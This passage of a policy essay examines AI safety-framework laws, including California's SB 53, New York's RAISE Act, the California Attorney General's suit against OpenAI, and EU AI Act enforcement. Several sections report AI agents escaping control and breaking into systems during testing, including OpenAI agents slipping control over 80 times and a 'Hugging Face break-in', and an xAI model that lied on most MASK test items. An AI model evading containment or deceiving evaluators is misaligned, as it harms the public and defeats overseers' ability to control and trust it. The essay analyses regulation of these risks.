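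New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies further proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

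These state laws may not last. Gallagher reports that in March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws without creating a federal requirement for safety frameworks. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill by mid-November. Companies can also challenge disclosure laws in court. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* describes xAI's attempt to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

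### The missing risk tiers

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework as its policy under SB 53, covering four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project reads the framework as a commitment to place each new model in a tier from one to three for each risk. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing any tiers.

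OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project points out that this framework has no category for loss of control. The omission was conspicuous because the Hugging Face break-in had happened two months earlier.

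The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company some room for argument. OpenAI says it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers" and reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. The framework sets out no tiers for manipulation and calls most of its approach to loss-of-control tiers exploratory. These passages describe how OpenAI assesses models internally and do not themselves promise that it will publish each result.

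But that would not fully answer the complaint. When a large developer releases a new model, SB 53 separately requires it to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it makes under its framework. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI assessed loss of control under its framework. If it did, it should have published a summary of the results. If it did not, it would need to explain why an assessment was not "appropriate and practicable" for models like these.

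The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million, one ten-thousandth of the $30 billion OpenAI was reportedly seeking from investors that month. But assigning a tier to a model the company has already tested should cost very little, so the small penalty does not by itself explain the omission.

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February, after OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. It said this classification should have triggered additional safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI answered that the relevant wording was "ambiguous", and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods (Fortune, 2026). Gallagher, writing for a Midas Project publication, adds that OpenAI had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators found the wording clear, but no independent body had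 the job of settling the dispute before release.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta has not announced a case under SB 53 over the missing tiers. His office was already investigating the Hugging Face break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Bonta sued on 16 November.

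The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control, then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI had told the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by supplying mainly public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

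*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers or obstructs the community, but none under SB 53. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI fix its practices, return money gained through unfair competition and pay $2,500 for each violation of the competition law. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total can grow quickly when there are many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was so high because the company had made many separate deceptive communications.

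The case shows how a voluntary policy can matter in court even if no statute requires the company to follow it. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies while telling the public that it had appropriate safeguards. If the state proves this, the gap between policy and practice will be evidence of deception. But the state sued four months after the break-in and says it still lacks a full account of the incidents. Anyone trying to stop a particular test or release would have needed that information much earlier.

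### The EU's code of practice and its enforcement

The EU combines legal duties with a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act states these duties broadly, and the code gives the details.

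Following the code carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard, which brings a formal presumption of compliance. But signatories can use the code to show compliance in a way regulators have already accepted. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

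Like SB 53, that chapter requires each signatory to write a safety framework and follow it. It goes further by naming four risks that every signatory must consider, the same four that appear in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI wrote that framework to satisfy SB 53 and to serve as the public summary that the code asks for. Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office their full framework and a report on each model, so European officials can compare a developer's promises with evidence that the public does not see.

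On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the general-purpose duties. As The Next Web reported that month, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

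The first major test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both had disclosed break-ins by their agents during tests. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this testing. If they are right, the Commission could enforce the Act on the models a company sells but not on the experiments in which the break-ins happened.

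### Do penalties for broken promises lead to weaker promises?

The main objection to making developers follow their own policies is that they will respond by promising less. Suppose a developer gains 5 in goodwill from a precise safety promise and 3 from a vague one. Without a law, it prefers the precise promise. Now suppose a law punishes broken promises, and the developer expects to lose 8 under it if its promise is precise but only 1 if it is vague, because a vague promise is harder to break. The precise promise now leaves it with a net loss of 3 and the vague one with a net gain of 2, so it chooses the vague one.

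Anthropic's documents fit this prediction best. The company endorsed SB 53 and already had a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. But shortly before the Act took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026 to remove its commitment to pause.

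OpenAI also has two documents, and the comparison is less one-sided. Its legal framework covers more risks than its voluntary one, adding loss of control and manipulation, but is not clearly more demanding. In the legal framework, OpenAI promises measures "as appropriate" and does not tie particular safeguards to particular tiers. It also says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, although OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable.

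A lawyer might advise a developer against making precise commitments because they make it easier to see when the developer's conduct conflicts with them. For example, an xAI policy from August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, and the company argued that the limit did not apply to that model. If xAI had promised only to keep dishonesty "within acceptable limits", critics would have had much less to cite.

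It is unclear how much of this vagueness the law caused. OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened important commitments in the first half of 2025, before SB 53 passed, and many voluntary frameworks were already vague. OpenAI also gives an innocent reason for having two documents, which is that the law uses its own definitions and computing thresholds, while the company wants its voluntary policy to evolve and sometimes go further. And if the maximum penalty is too small to deter violations, as critics believe, it should also be too small to make companies rewrite their policies. The objection therefore holds only if developers fear something else, such as an official finding that they broke the law or the use of their own words in a private lawsuit.

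One remedy is for the law to set minimum content, so that an empty framework is itself a violation. In the example above, if vagueness also carried an expected penalty of 8, a vague framework would leave the developer with a loss of 5, and it would do better to write a precise one. SB 53 already specifies which subjects a framework must cover, so omitting model security would be unlawful, but it doesn't set a minimum for what the framework must say about them. Similarly, the EU's list of four risks required OpenAI to include manipulation but let it describe its approach as exploratory.

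Legislators could require measurable thresholds, with a safeguard attached to each one. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that politicians should not write technical standards, but objects to leaving the task to the companies that must meet them. She points to accounting as a model, where an expert non-profit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Hadfield and Clark have proposed a version for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways to achieve them. Either arrangement would give auditors a better standard to check against than a company's own wording.

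A law could also make it harder for developers to weaken their own policies. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its reasons after a major change to its policy. A stronger rule would require notice beforehand, or hold the developer to the old policy for any model it had already started training. This would stop a company from lowering a requirement just before a model had to meet it. But it might also delay a sensible correction, so the rule would need an exception for changes that an independent evaluator agreed did not reduce safety.

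When a company has a strong voluntary policy and a weak legally required one, laws against deception give the voluntary policy some legal force, because they cover misleading statements in either document. Anthropic, for instance, would risk breaking these laws if it advertised its voluntary safeguards to customers while secretly ignoring them. However, a company can still openly withdraw a promise, and these laws give it another reason to make fewer specific claims.

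Common rules would also ease a company's fear of being the only one bound by a costly promise. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI's new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and raises the question of how similar requirements would affect competitors. A company that has already paid for such measures has less to lose from a law that makes its rivals pay too. This gives OpenAI a commercial motive, but it does not make the request wrong. A requirement on every large developer removes much of the advantage one of them could gain by promising less than the others.
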